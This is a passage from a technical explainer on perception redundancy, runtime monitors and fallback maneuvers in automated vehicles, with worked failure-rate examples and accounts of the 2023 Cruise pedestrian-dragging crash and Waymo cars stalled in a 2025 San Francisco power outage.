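In a Simplex design, one component drives and another can overrule it. In a voting design, all channels have equal authority, and the voting rule determines which kind of error becomes rare. The table assumes that each channel misses 1 in 10,000 hazards, reports a ghost in 1 in 10,000 situations where the road is clear, and fails independently of the others.

| The car brakes if | Missed hazards | Braking for ghosts |
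|---|---|---|
| its only channel requests it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| either of two channels requests it | 1 in 100 million | 2 in 10,000 |
| both of two channels request it | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| any of three channels requests it | 1 in a trillion | 3 in 10,000 |
| at least two of three channels request it | 3 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million |

Only the last rule makes both errors rare. BMW uses a version of it in Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system for highway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified form. The radar, camera and lidar channels each track objects and check whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If at least two request emergency braking, the car brakes. A separate "comfort channel", which merges data from all the sensors, handles ordinary driving,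 and the vote matters only when that channel doesn't react enough.

Werling and colleagues also show why voting appeals to people who have to prove that a system is safe. In their example, the three sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is then

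p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

If BMW tested only the complete car, it would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to support the same figure, a hundred times as many encounters. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe BMW's actual sensors. The saving also depends entirely on the sensors failing independently.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines a vote with a switch like the one in Simplex. Several neural networks process camera and lidar data, and a "Function Monitor" compares the objects they detect in a zone around the car that grows with speed. If one network's output differs from the majority's, the system excludes it from the merged result. A second path, with no learned parts, groups lidar points into clusters and classifies them by fixed rules about shape and size, such as a rectangle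 for a vehicle and a cylinder for a pedestrian. An "Anomaly Monitor", itself a neural network, switches to this path when the camera image looks unlike the training data.

The researchers tested each monitor in one scene in a parking lot, using a Volkswagen ID.3. In the first scene, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera network reported a truck, while the lidar network assigned no class to the box. The Function Monitor flagged the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. With only two networks, there could be no majority, so the vote remained untested. The networks differed only about the class of an object that was really there, and Perception Simplex would have ignored that difference.

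In the second scene, a person lay on the road. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the network on the recording, it recognized the person and the monitor raised no alarm. Retesting in the same situation is only weak evidence that the network would recognize people in other unusual postures.

Aslam and colleagues call these tests qualitative and haven't yet tested the switch to the non-learned path. The monitor reacts only to unfamiliar images, so the learned path would stay in control during errors on familiar ones, unless its networks disagreed.

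### One cause, two failures

The probability that two channels miss the same pedestrian is

P(A and B miss) = P(A misses) · P(B misses, given that A misses)

If perception channels A and B fail independently, the chance that B misses a pedestrian A has missed is B's ordinary miss rate. Two channels that each miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000 then both miss 1 in 100 million. But if 1 percent of A's misses have a cause that also disables B, the chance that B misses a pedestrian A has missed rises to about 1 percent. Both channels then miss about 1 pedestrian in a million, a hundred times the rate for independent channels.

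A condition such as fog can make both perception channels miss the same pedestrian even if it disables neither, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose 1 percent of pedestrian encounters happen in fog, where each channel misses 9 in 1,000, and each misses only 1 in 100,000 otherwise. Each channel's average miss rate is then about 1 in 10,000. Even if the channels' misses are independent of each other both in fog and outside it, both channels miss the same pedestrian in about 0.8 of every million encounters, nearly always in fog.

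Shared causes of failure limit the benefit of improving each channel. If engineers make both channels ten times as reliable, the rate at which both fail together falls by a factor of 100 when failures are independent, but only by a factor of 10 if 1 percent of the misses still share a cause.

Testing the channels separately can't show how often both miss in the same encounter. About 30,000 encounters without a miss are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that one channel misses no more than 1 in 10,000. Showing that B shares at most 1 percent of A's misses takes about 300 of those misses, or around 3 million encounters at that miss rate. Showing that the channels are as good as independent would take 300 million encounters, the same number as testing the joint rate directly. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) accordingly concludes that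 the benefit of redundancy for validation depends heavily on the system.

Engineers can shorten the search by deliberately looking for shared causes of error. Werling and colleagues vary conditions such as rain and the position of the obstacle on a test track and measure how each sensor responds. They keep even a weak influence in their model if it affects several channels. Rain, for instance, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the car's stopping distance. The tests can reveal only the causes that somebody thought to include. To keep training from introducing the same errors into several channels, they propose training each channel's networks on a separate dataset.

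### What Mobileye and NVIDIA describe

Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance and automated driving systems, builds one perception channel from cameras alone and another from radar and lidar. Each channel has to detect everything by itself. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* contrasts this with the common practice of merging data from all the sensors into a single picture. Mobileye calculates the probability of missing a critical object by multiplying the two channels' miss probabilities, which is correct only if the channels fail independently.

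An earlier paper from the company's researchers, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), is more careful because it allows for dependence between channels. It gives the miss rate of a two-out-of-three vote as at most 3cp², where p is the highest miss rate of any channel and c accounts for the dependence. If p is 1 in 10,000 and the channels are independent (c = 1), the bound is 3 in 100 million. If the channels share 1 percent of their misses, c is 100 and the bound rises to 3 in a million.

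Shared failures can make a design miss its target. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) multiplies the failure rates of two sensing systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours. This gives one joint failure in 100 million hours, ten times better than its goal of one in 10 million. If 1 percent of failures were shared, the two systems would fail together once in 1 million hours, which misses the goal.

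Voting also works only for yes-or-no decisions. If three channels produce three different paths, there may be no majority. Mobileye addresses this with a scheme called primary-guardian-fallback. The primary system proposes a path, and the guardian only checks whether that path is safe. If the guardian rejects it, the car follows a path from the fallback, which Mobileye defines as a second complete driving system. If the guardian wrongly rejects a good path, the car still gets a good one as long as the fallback works. As in a two-out-of-three vote, at least two parts have to fail before the car follows a bad path. Mobileye gives no measured rates for how often the parts fail together.

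NVIDIA's design is closer to Simplex. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a Level 2 car, an end-to-end network does the main driving while what NVIDIA calls a "parallel classical safety stack" runs beside it. NVIDIA describes the functions of its safety layer as deterministic and rule-based. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the CES trade show in 2026 that an evaluator switches between the two. When confidence is low, "we go back to a simpler, safer guardrail system", TechInformed quoted him as saying.

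If the evaluator measures confidence using the learned driver's own estimate, it will let confident errors through, including many missed detections. An evaluator that compares the planned path with obstacles detected by the second stack could catch these errors. But glare would affect both stacks if they used the same cameras. NVIDIA's descriptions contain no figures for how often the safety stack intervenes or how often it is right.

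### False overrides

A checker that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly brakes in one decision out of a million, it does so about every 28 hours. If the main system misses a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours, the checker would brake unnecessarily about 360 times for each time it was needed. Some of those stops could cause rear-end collisions. Requiring an obstacle to persist for several frames would reduce unnecessary stops, but it would also delay braking for real obstacles.

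*SafetyNet* (2021) tested a rule-based layer over a learned planner in simulation. The layer replaced planned paths that left the road or conflicted with the predicted movements of other road users. Collisions fell by 95 percent and close calls by 40 percent, but overly passive driving increased by 29.5 percent. Because the layer relied on the system's own predictions, the result mainly concerns planning errors and doesn't show that such a layer would catch a pedestrian the perception system missed.

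An override is less harsh when a better alternative is available. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared ways of handling faults in simulation. A system that only enforced RSS distances had to brake at 8 m/s² and couldn't continue the trip when an object remained ahead. A design with three complete channels could switch to another channel's plan and needed such hard braking in only one test, at higher speeds. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) uses a gentler guard, which picks the permitted command closest to the one the learned driver proposed.

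*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that handovers and votes between redundant systems add their own failure modes, which research on safety algorithms tends to neglect.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

The best argument for using only cameras is that a poor second channel may do more harm than good. If a radar misses half of the pedestrians that the cameras miss, adding it only halves the number that the car fails to detect. But if the car brakes whenever either channel requests it, every false radar detection causes braking. If developers make the software ignore the radar in doubtful cases, the radar stops being a backup. This is a stronger version of Musk's argument that radar added more noise than signal. Cameras are also cheap, so a company can equip more cars and collect more data on rare situations. Even Mobileye, a Tesla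 competitor, grants that camera-centric designs are more affordable and that lidar's cost makes it hard to sell to a wider market.

With driver assistance, the driver is also supposed to watch the road. This adds a separate perception channel, but not a fully independent one. Fog and darkness impair eyes as well as cameras, and a driver who has come to rely on the system may be looking elsewhere when it fails.

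Using several kinds of sensor helps because a single cause can make all sensors of one kind fail together. A low sun can blind every forward camera at once, so a second camera adds almost nothing. If a lidar detects 99 percent of the pedestrians that the cameras lose in glare, it cuts those misses by a factor of 100. In fog, radar has a similar advantage over both cameras and lidar. Mobileye argues that merging the sensors too early loses this advantage, and that fusion makes driving comfortable but is bad for safety.

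For a car without a driver, the argument for multiple sensors is stronger, at least in glare and fog. A camera-only car could slow down or refuse to drive in such conditions, but it would have to recognize them in time, and NHTSA doubts that Tesla's cars do so reliably. Extra sensors don't always prevent crashes either, as the Tempe crash showed. The most useful figure for settling the dispute would be the share of dangerous camera misses that a car's radar and lidar also miss, broken down by weather and light, but neither side's public case includes it.

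## Planning and triggering the fallback maneuver

After a monitor or a backup channel reveals that perception has failed, the car still has to get somewhere safe, and if it only then starts looking for a place to stop, it may lack the information to find one. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, demonstrate this with a simulated drone that crosses a road. The drone locates itself with a camera, and if the camera fails, it has to land somewhere other than the road. One controller planned a landing only after the failure, using the last position estimate, and the drone came down on the road. Another slowed the drone before the road, kept the near side within reach, and let the drone cross only after finding a path from which it could still land on the far side.

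### What counts as a valid fallback

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* defines this requirement formally. Let x_k be the car's state at step k, X_safe the states that meet the safety constraints, and X_MRC the states that count as a minimal risk condition. A fallback is valid if there is a finite number of steps K such that

x_k ∈ X_safe for 0 ≤ k ≤ K, and x_k ∈ X_MRC for all k ≥ K

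The car has to stay safe on the way to its stopping place, reach it in finite time and then remain there. A car that keeps driving slowly and safely but never finds a shoulder to stop on doesn't meet these requirements.

The review also describes an "inevitable failure set", which contains the states from which every possible command leads to failure. A car doing 50 km/h is in this set if it is 10 meters from a wall and has no room to steer around it. Even a correct alarm at that point is too late to prevent the crash. Either the alarm has to come earlier, or the planner has to keep the car out of the set before anyone knows whether perception will fail.

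Most published methods for handling sensor faults respond only after an alarm. According to the review, many of them assume instant detection, but real faults are often gradual or ambiguous, so the car may respond late or keep switching between normal driving and fallback. The alternative is to plan for several outcomes at once. The planner computes a shared first segment of the path that suits all of them, with a separate continuation for each. If perception reports a pedestrian who may not be real, the car could slow slightly so that it can still either stop or drive on, and decide once later frames show whether the pedestrian is there.

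### Choosing how strongly to respond

A car that has lost some of its perception has several fallback options, which differ in how much perception they require.

| Response | What the car must still perceive | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The road ahead, at shorter range | The problem remains |
| Restrict functions, such as lane changes and left turns | Its own lane and the traffic in it | The car may get stuck behind an obstacle |
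| Pull over | A free shoulder and the traffic in any lane it crosses | Needs the most time and perception |
| Stop in the lane | Its own lane, as far as the stopping point | The car blocks traffic |
| Hand over to a driver | Enough to keep driving until the driver is ready | Nobody knows how long that will take |

The best place to stop is therefore the hardest to reach when perception is poor. A car with a slowly fogging camera should pull over while it can still check the shoulder. A car that has suddenly lost all its outside sensors can only stop along a path it already knows. (The section on when stopping creates its own danger covers what can happen next.)

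The review describes an extreme case, a "Blind Safe Stop" for power failures, in which the car relies only on wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors. These measure how far the car has traveled and how sharply it is turning, but small errors add up. If the car's heading is off by 1 degree, it drifts 0.4 meters sideways over 25 meters and 1.7 meters over 100, which is about half a lane. Blind driving is therefore plausible for a short stop, but much less so if the car must travel far to find a shoulder.

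Some systems avoid a sudden switch. One method in the review continuously widens the safety margin as perception becomes less certain. This makes driving smoother, but the margin is too small if the system underestimates its uncertainty. Another method places imaginary obstacles throughout the area that the sensors can't cover, so that the planner avoids it.

### How long the last good picture lasts

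For a fallback that relies on the last trusted picture of the road, the times have to satisfy

detection delay + confirmation + maneuver ≤ time for which the picture stays valid

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h with a camera that runs at ten frames a second, and the last good frame arrives at time zero. The monitor flags every frame after that, starting at 0.1 seconds, and raises the alarm after five in a row, at 0.5 seconds. The brakes take another 0.3 seconds to act. The table uses 7 m/s² for hard braking and 3 m/s² for gentle braking.

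| Response | Time since the last good frame | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard in the lane | 2.8 s | 25 m |
| Brake gently in the lane | 5.4 s | 43 m |
| Move to the shoulder in 4 s, then brake gently | 9.4 s | 99 m |
| Driver needs 6 s from the alarm, then brakes hard | 8.5 s | 104 m |

If the last picture showed a clear lane for 40 meters, only the hard stop fits within that distance. The picture also becomes outdated as other people move. A pedestrian 5 meters to the side of the car's path, walking at 2 m/s, could reach it in 2.5 seconds. The car would then still be moving at 7 km/h under hard braking and 32 km/h under gentle braking.

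Skipping the confirmation would bring the car to a hard stop within 2.4 seconds, but with many more false alarms. The car can also drive more slowly beforehand. If the picture stays valid for 2.5 seconds and the delays add up to 0.8, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

v = 7 · (2.5 − 0.8) = 11.9 m/s

or 43 km/h. This limit has to apply while perception is still working, since it is too late to slow down afterward. A radar that keeps working after the camera fails can extend the budget by updating part of the picture.

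### Fallback-Safe MPC

In model predictive control (MPC), the controller uses a model of the vehicle to predict its motion over a short period, finds the best sequence of commands that respects all constraints, and carries out only the first command. It then plans again with new measurements. Sinha and colleagues adapted this method so that a fallback is always ready.

They start with a bound on the perception error in normal conditions. If x is the vehicle's true state, x̂ the estimate from perception and E the set of tolerable errors, perception counts as reliable as long as

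x − x̂ ∈ E

The controller allows for every possible error within the bound E, much as the margins described earlier do. A large E makes the vehicle drive more cautiously all the time, while a small E triggers the fallback more often.

The recovery set is the set of states in which the vehicle can remain safe without the suspect perception. For example, a drone that has landed in a field no longer needs to detect obstacles in the air. The vehicle must be able to stay in the set using only measurements that remain trustworthy, such as its speed.

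At each step, the controller plans one sequence of commands for the trip and another for the fallback. The fallback must keep the vehicle safe and bring it into the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, for every error in E and every disturbance within known limits. The two sequences must begin with the same command, so the next command never rules out the fallback. If the monitor raises the alarm one step later, the rest of the fallback sequence is ready.

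For example, suppose a car doing 10 m/s plans every 0.1 seconds and can brake at 5 m/s². Perception puts a stopped truck 16 meters ahead, with an error of at most 1 meter, so the truck is at least 15 meters away. Driving on for one more step takes 1 meter and stopping takes 10, so the car may continue. It may do so until the estimate falls to 12 meters, and after that it has to brake. Finishing the stop requires no further information about the truck. (The full method needs somewhat more room, because the estimate itself may shift from one step to the next.)

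### Calibrating the alarm

All this depends on the monitor raising the alarm no later than the first step at which the error exceeds the bound. Sinha and colleagues set the monitor's threshold with a form of conformal prediction. They record runs in which they know the true state, and from each run in which perception fails, they keep only the monitor's score when the error first exceeds the bound. Keeping one score per run avoids the problem of clustered errors, because frames within a run resemble one another but the runs are independent.

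If A is the number of recorded violations and δ a chosen tolerance, the probability that the monitor misses a violation is at most

δ + 1/(A + 1)

With 50 recorded violations and δ = 0.08, the bound on the miss rate is just under 10 percent. The monitor then raises the alarm whenever the score exceeds the fifth lowest of the 50 recorded scores. The bound holds even if the score is a poor indicator of errors, but a poor score causes many false alarms. Limiting misses to 10 percent takes at least nine recorded violations, and limiting them to one in 1,000 takes at least 999. Each must be a real perception failure for which someone knows the right answer.

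The resulting guarantee is that the vehicle respects its safety limits throughout a run with at least the chosen probability. It requires that

- a valid fallback exists at the start
- the vehicle model and the limits on disturbances are correct
- the measurements used in the fallback stay accurate
- the test runs come from the same mix of conditions as the calibration runs

If conditions change, the guarantee weakens by an amount that usually can't be calculated. The guarantee also leaves no time to confirm a warning. A monitor that waits for five flagged frames would need a controller that keeps the fallback available for those extra frames, as AESOP does while it waits for a language model's output.

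### Tests with a drone and an aircraft

In another drone simulation, the camera failed during a landing. The new controller broke off the landing and flew up into open space, while an ordinary controller that relied on the camera crashed. Both drone tests gave the new controller a perfect monitor, so they show only the value of planning ahead.

The monitor was part of a separate simulation, in which an aircraft taxied down a runway. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centerline. Errors of up to 7 degrees and 1.3 meters counted as tolerable. The aircraft had to stay within 6 meters of the centerline, and its fallback was to brake to a stop. In an earlier demonstration without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs.

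Sinha and colleagues used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing, with rain, snow and other changes in conditions. The share of violations that went undetected stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting they tried. False alarms were close to zero even with the limit set at 5 percent. With a limit of 10 percent, the aircraft never left the runway. Over 80 percent of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

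Both tests were simulations, not road tests. The aircraft had no traffic around it, so being stopped was safe by definition, and it could always stop by braking in a straight line. But a car stopped in a live lane can be in danger from other vehicles. The method also can't return to normal driving after an alarm, which may be acceptable for an aircraft on a runway but would make a robotaxi end its trip after every false alarm.

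### Fail-safe trajectories for cars

In traffic, a stopping path that is free now may be blocked in three seconds. In *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Magdici and Althoff always kept an emergency maneuver available that could stop the car without a collision, as long as surrounding vehicles stayed within a predicted range of behavior. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff made the planning fast enough to run on a real car and tested it on one.

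The car's ordinary planner proposes a path based on what other road users will most likely do. A separate program then calculates every place they could reach without breaking traffic rules. It looks for the last point on the proposed path from which the car could still avoid all of those places, and attaches an emergency path, called a fail-safe trajectory, at that point. The emergency path must end in a state the car can keep safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place or following another car at a sufficient distance. If the program finds such a path, the car may follow the new plan up to the point where the emergency path begins. If it doesn't, the car continues with its previous plan, including the emergency path already attached to it.

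This rule keeps the car safe at each step because the car starts at a standstill, which is safe, and then either accepts a plan with a verified ending or falls back on one it verified earlier. *Better Safe Than Sorry*, a 2024 paper on decision-making, applies the same principle by requiring each of a car's driving behaviors to supply a fail-safe trajectory along with the planned one.

An emergency path can involve braking or swerving. Moving over one lane takes 1.2 seconds with the values Pek and Althoff used, which were a 3.5-meter lane, a 0.3-second steering delay and a sideways acceleration limit of 8 m/s². At 50 km/h, a car needs about 17 meters to swerve around a stopped vehicle and 18 to stop behind it, braking at 7 m/s² after the same delay. At 100 km/h, it needs 34 meters to swerve and 63 to stop. Swerving has a greater advantage at high speed, but it requires a free lane, and the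 car has to confirm that the lane is free.

A BMW remained safe in all 127 test drives, some around foam dummies and some around simulated road users. In one, a deliberately bad planner drove the BMW toward a foam car without reacting to it, but the BMW followed the emergency path and stopped just in front of the foam car. In another, the BMW swerved onto the shoulder when a simulated car cut in and braked.

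Pek and Althoff also recorded four drives in afternoon traffic near Munich, with a person driving, and later checked what the software would have done. On the drive with the most interventions, it made 6,157 checks and would have intervened in 101, or 1.6 percent. They judged 47 of these interventions justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely. The other 54 were unnecessary, and 33 of those occurred because the software didn't include right-of-way rules and predicted that oncoming cars would turn across the car's path.

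A drive lasted only about 23 minutes, so even this small share, 54 unnecessary interventions, would be about 140 an hour if each were counted separately. There were fewer separate events, since one car entering a parking area accounted for seven interventions. The longest unnecessary intervention would have slowed the car by 30 percent for less than two seconds, and most of the causes look fixable. The software never controlled the car on these drives, so we can't tell from them how other drivers would have reacted to the braking.

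*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. The car followed only safe paths, even with a planner that ignored all other road users. "Safe" here means that the car causes no accident as long as others obey the traffic rules, so the proof does not cover situations such as another driver running a red light. The software looks three to six seconds ahead, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*.

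Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view, so their method doesn't account for missed detections. If glare hides a pedestrian, the software can verify a path straight through her as safe. Worse, each new plan replaces the previous one, so a plan made when the road wrongly appears empty can replace one made while she was still visible.

A fail-safe trajectory can still help if a monitor notices the failure, because the car can finish it without new perception. But the car would need the trajectory planned from the last trusted frame, and it would have to be able to switch to it after the monitor's delay. Under the time budget above, the car would have to keep fail-safe trajectories from at least half a second ago and accept a new plan only if it could still switch to the old ones. The published method doesn't do this, though it seems like a natural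 extension.

### Safe commands that lead to a dead end

A car can avoid every collision and still end up where it can't complete its trip. Waymo's cars, for example, hit nothing when they wrongly drove between the cones of a closed lane. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) studied this kind of error in a highway simulator by giving the car faulty high-level commands that led it to skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up the time or fuel allowed for the trip. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command that would make the car unsafe or unable to finish the trip. The fallback then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

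Each method was tested on the same 108 runs. Without a monitor, the car completed 44 percent of them. A Simplex design that checked only driving safety detected none of the faulty commands, so the completion rate stayed at 44 percent. A monitor that checked whether the car was currently breaking a mission rule detected 41 percent of the faults, but the rate was still 44 percent because its alarms often came too late. The new monitor raised the completion rate to 73 percent. Looking one step ahead gave 52 percent, and looking four steps ahead gave 72 percent.

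Tsai and Hariri analyzed 30 runs that failed despite their monitor. The fallback started in all 30 but wasn't enough. They conclude that the main weakness is the fallback rather than detection. This fits most of the cases, but detection was late or absent in nine. The car also violated a driving safety limit in 24 runs, and 21 runs took place in dense traffic. Slowing down in the lane was evidently a poor response in many of these situations.

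The study injected faults into commands, not perception, so its percentages don't apply to missed pedestrians. But a fallback can likewise leave a car with no safe option. For example, a car with a failing camera may pass the last wide shoulder before a long tunnel because the road ahead is clear. Checking each command for collisions wouldn't prevent this, but requiring the car to keep a usable stopping place within reach would.

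### When the fallback is a person

Handing over to a driver can make up for information the car is missing, since the driver can look at the road, but the time this takes varies widely. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone.

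Many takeover experiments put drivers under time pressure. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. They took from about 2 to 26 seconds. The median was roughly 4.6 seconds for people who had been monitoring the system and 6.1 for those who had been reading a newspaper.

A designer has to plan for drivers who are slow to take over as well as the average driver. At 100 km/h, a car covers 75 meters in 2.7 seconds, 169 meters in 6.1 seconds and more than 700 meters in 26 seconds. The last perception data the car trusted rarely stays valid that long. Measured takeover times usually end when the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button, which someone who has just looked up from a newspaper may do before understanding what is ahead.

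At Level 3, the system therefore needs a fallback of its own for the seconds before the driver responds. It can start slowing the car while it requests a takeover. If a car traveling at 100 km/h starts braking gently at 2 m/s² when the request is made, after 6 seconds it has slowed to 57 km/h and traveled 131 meters, instead of the 167 it would have covered at constant speed. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car can continue braking to a stop. The contingency-planning review also describes shared-control systems that estimate whether the driver can take over safely before handing over control.

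At Level 2, the driver should already be watching and may need much less time. But the driver in the dust cloud example had only 1.4 seconds, about half the average takeover time in the 129 studies, so a driver who had stopped paying attention would probably have reacted too late.

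## When stopping creates its own danger

Nearly every fallback described so far ends with the car stopped. A stopped car can't drive into anyone and needs no perception to stay where it is, but it also can't get out of the way of moving vehicles. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails* that these fallbacks assume the surrounding traffic can adapt to a stopped car.

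The term "minimal risk condition" can mislead, because the stopped state it refers to need not be the one with the lowest risk, as Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a maneuver made without analyzing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk maneuver, even if it ends in a minimal risk condition, because any other maneuver may also end in one.

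### Where the car comes to rest

The danger to a stopped car depends largely on the speed of the traffic behind it. Drivers take about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, according to research cited in a crash analysis published by the robotaxi company Cruise (2024). To stop in time if they then brake at 7 m/s², they have to notice the stopped car from 42 to 55 meters away at 50 km/h, and from 111 to 138 meters away at 100 km/h. A driver doing 100 km/h who notices it at 80 meters and takes 2.5 seconds to respond will hit it at 90 km/h.

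The danger also grows the longer the car stays stopped. If 1,200 vehicles an hour use the lane, a ten-minute stop forces about 200 drivers to brake or change lanes. If one driver in 100,000 did neither, one such stop in 500 would end in a crash.

*Automated vehicles* (2026) treats stopping in a motorway lane as usually unsafe, and the hard shoulder as usually the least risky place to stop. Stopping in the lane is less risky on slower roads. The table also covers junctions and rail crossings.

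| Stopping place | Danger from other traffic | Obstruction | Emergency services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | High, because of the speed difference | One lane, with a queue behind it | The queue may delay them |
| Lane of a city street | Lower | Possibly the whole street, including buses and trams | The car may block an ambulance or a fire station |
| Hard shoulder | Usually lowest, though traffic passes close by | Little | The car may block a route they use |
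| Junction | Vehicles approach from several sides | Several directions at once | The car may block several routes |
| Rail crossing | Trains can't steer around the car | Road and railway | The car may block the road route across the tracks |

Stopping is most clearly the wrong response on a rail crossing. A passenger train braking at 1 m/s² from 100 km/h needs almost 400 meters to stop, and a heavy freight train usually needs far more. Human drivers therefore learn not to enter a crossing until there is room for the car on the far side.

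An automated driving system can follow the same rule if it plans for a failure in advance. If the danger zone at a crossing is 12 meters long and the car is 5 meters long, the car has to travel 17 meters to clear the zone, which takes about 2 seconds at 30 km/h. It should enter only if it could finish crossing using the last perception data it trusted. If perception fails halfway across, the car should keep going. The same reasoning applies to a junction, except that crossing traffic can make that data outdated sooner.

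When a car has already stopped in a motorway lane, *Automated vehicles* favors moving it to the shoulder where possible, but warns that a failing car could swerve into the left lane and stop somewhere even more dangerous.

### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

In San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and stopped, then moved again to reach a better place to stop, dragging her about 20 feet (6 meters). The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data, and Cruise published a redacted version of the firm's analysis.

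At about 9:29 p.m., the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light to cross Market Street. A human-driven Nissan was waiting in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars set off. A pedestrian then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

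The robotaxi had been tracking the pedestrian for half a minute. While she was in its lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software's predictions for the pedestrian and the Nissan were soon consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked only whether either of them would cross the robotaxi's path, so it did not respond to the possible collision.

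The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking and carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds. She then fell into the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. By then the perception system was recognizing her only intermittently. The robotaxi began braking a quarter of a second before impact because it detected an unidentified object in its path, and it hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

After the impact, Cruise's software had to choose between an emergency stop and a pull-over, based partly on what the car had hit and where. It was designed to treat every object other than a vehicle as a vulnerable person, so the missing "pedestrian" label didn't affect the choice. The location of the impact did affect it, and the software determined that from the object's last tracked position. The robotaxi's body blocked most of the lidar's view of the pedestrian, except for a raised leg that pointed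 toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which called for the milder response of pulling over to stop in the outermost lane.

The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the place where the car had stopped.

| Seconds after impact | What happened | What the software registered or did |
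|---|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hit the pedestrian | Recorded a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her | Activated the anti-lock brakes |
| 1.78 | The car came to a stop | Didn't accept the location |
| 1.83 | The car moved off, dragging her | Began to pull over |
| 3.8 | Her body held the car back and a wheel spun | Activated traction control |
| 5.8 | The wheels had turned by different amounts | Entered a degraded state and began to stop |
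| 8.8 | The car stopped for good | |

The car reached 7.7 mph during the pull-over. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to its left side camera throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware or software fault that could have contributed, so this is a case for ISO 21448, the standard that covers hazards caused by a system's limits rather than by faults.

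Exponent and Koopman differ on whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that braking would have prevented the impact if it had begun by the moment she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds beforehand. Koopman stresses that the car had enough time, but a system that first reacted at that moment would have needed to respond instantly. Exponent's figures suggest that the car could have stopped in time if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, although Exponent wrote that the impact may have been unavoidable even then. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, when the robotaxi was about 23 meters from the point of impact. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², it would have stopped in less than 9 meters.

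The dragging has a clearer cause. The fallback relied on the same faulty perception that had made it necessary. Perception had lost track of the pedestrian, so the collision software put her in the wrong place, and the car began to pull over without an independent check, as if nobody were in front of it or under it. The signal that finally ended the maneuver came from the wheels and didn't depend on recognizing objects. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

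The car could have stayed put without knowing what was around it. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car shouldn't move until it's clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath. He thinks a brief wait for remote help is justified even if the car blocks traffic. He also suggests that Cruise may have made its choice because it had faced heavy criticism for stranded robotaxis.

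When Cruise briefed regulators the next day, its staff didn't point out the dragging. They showed, or tried to show, video of it, but connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in early November.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power outage

Stopped cars can also block traffic, as Waymo's did in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped in front of intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them.

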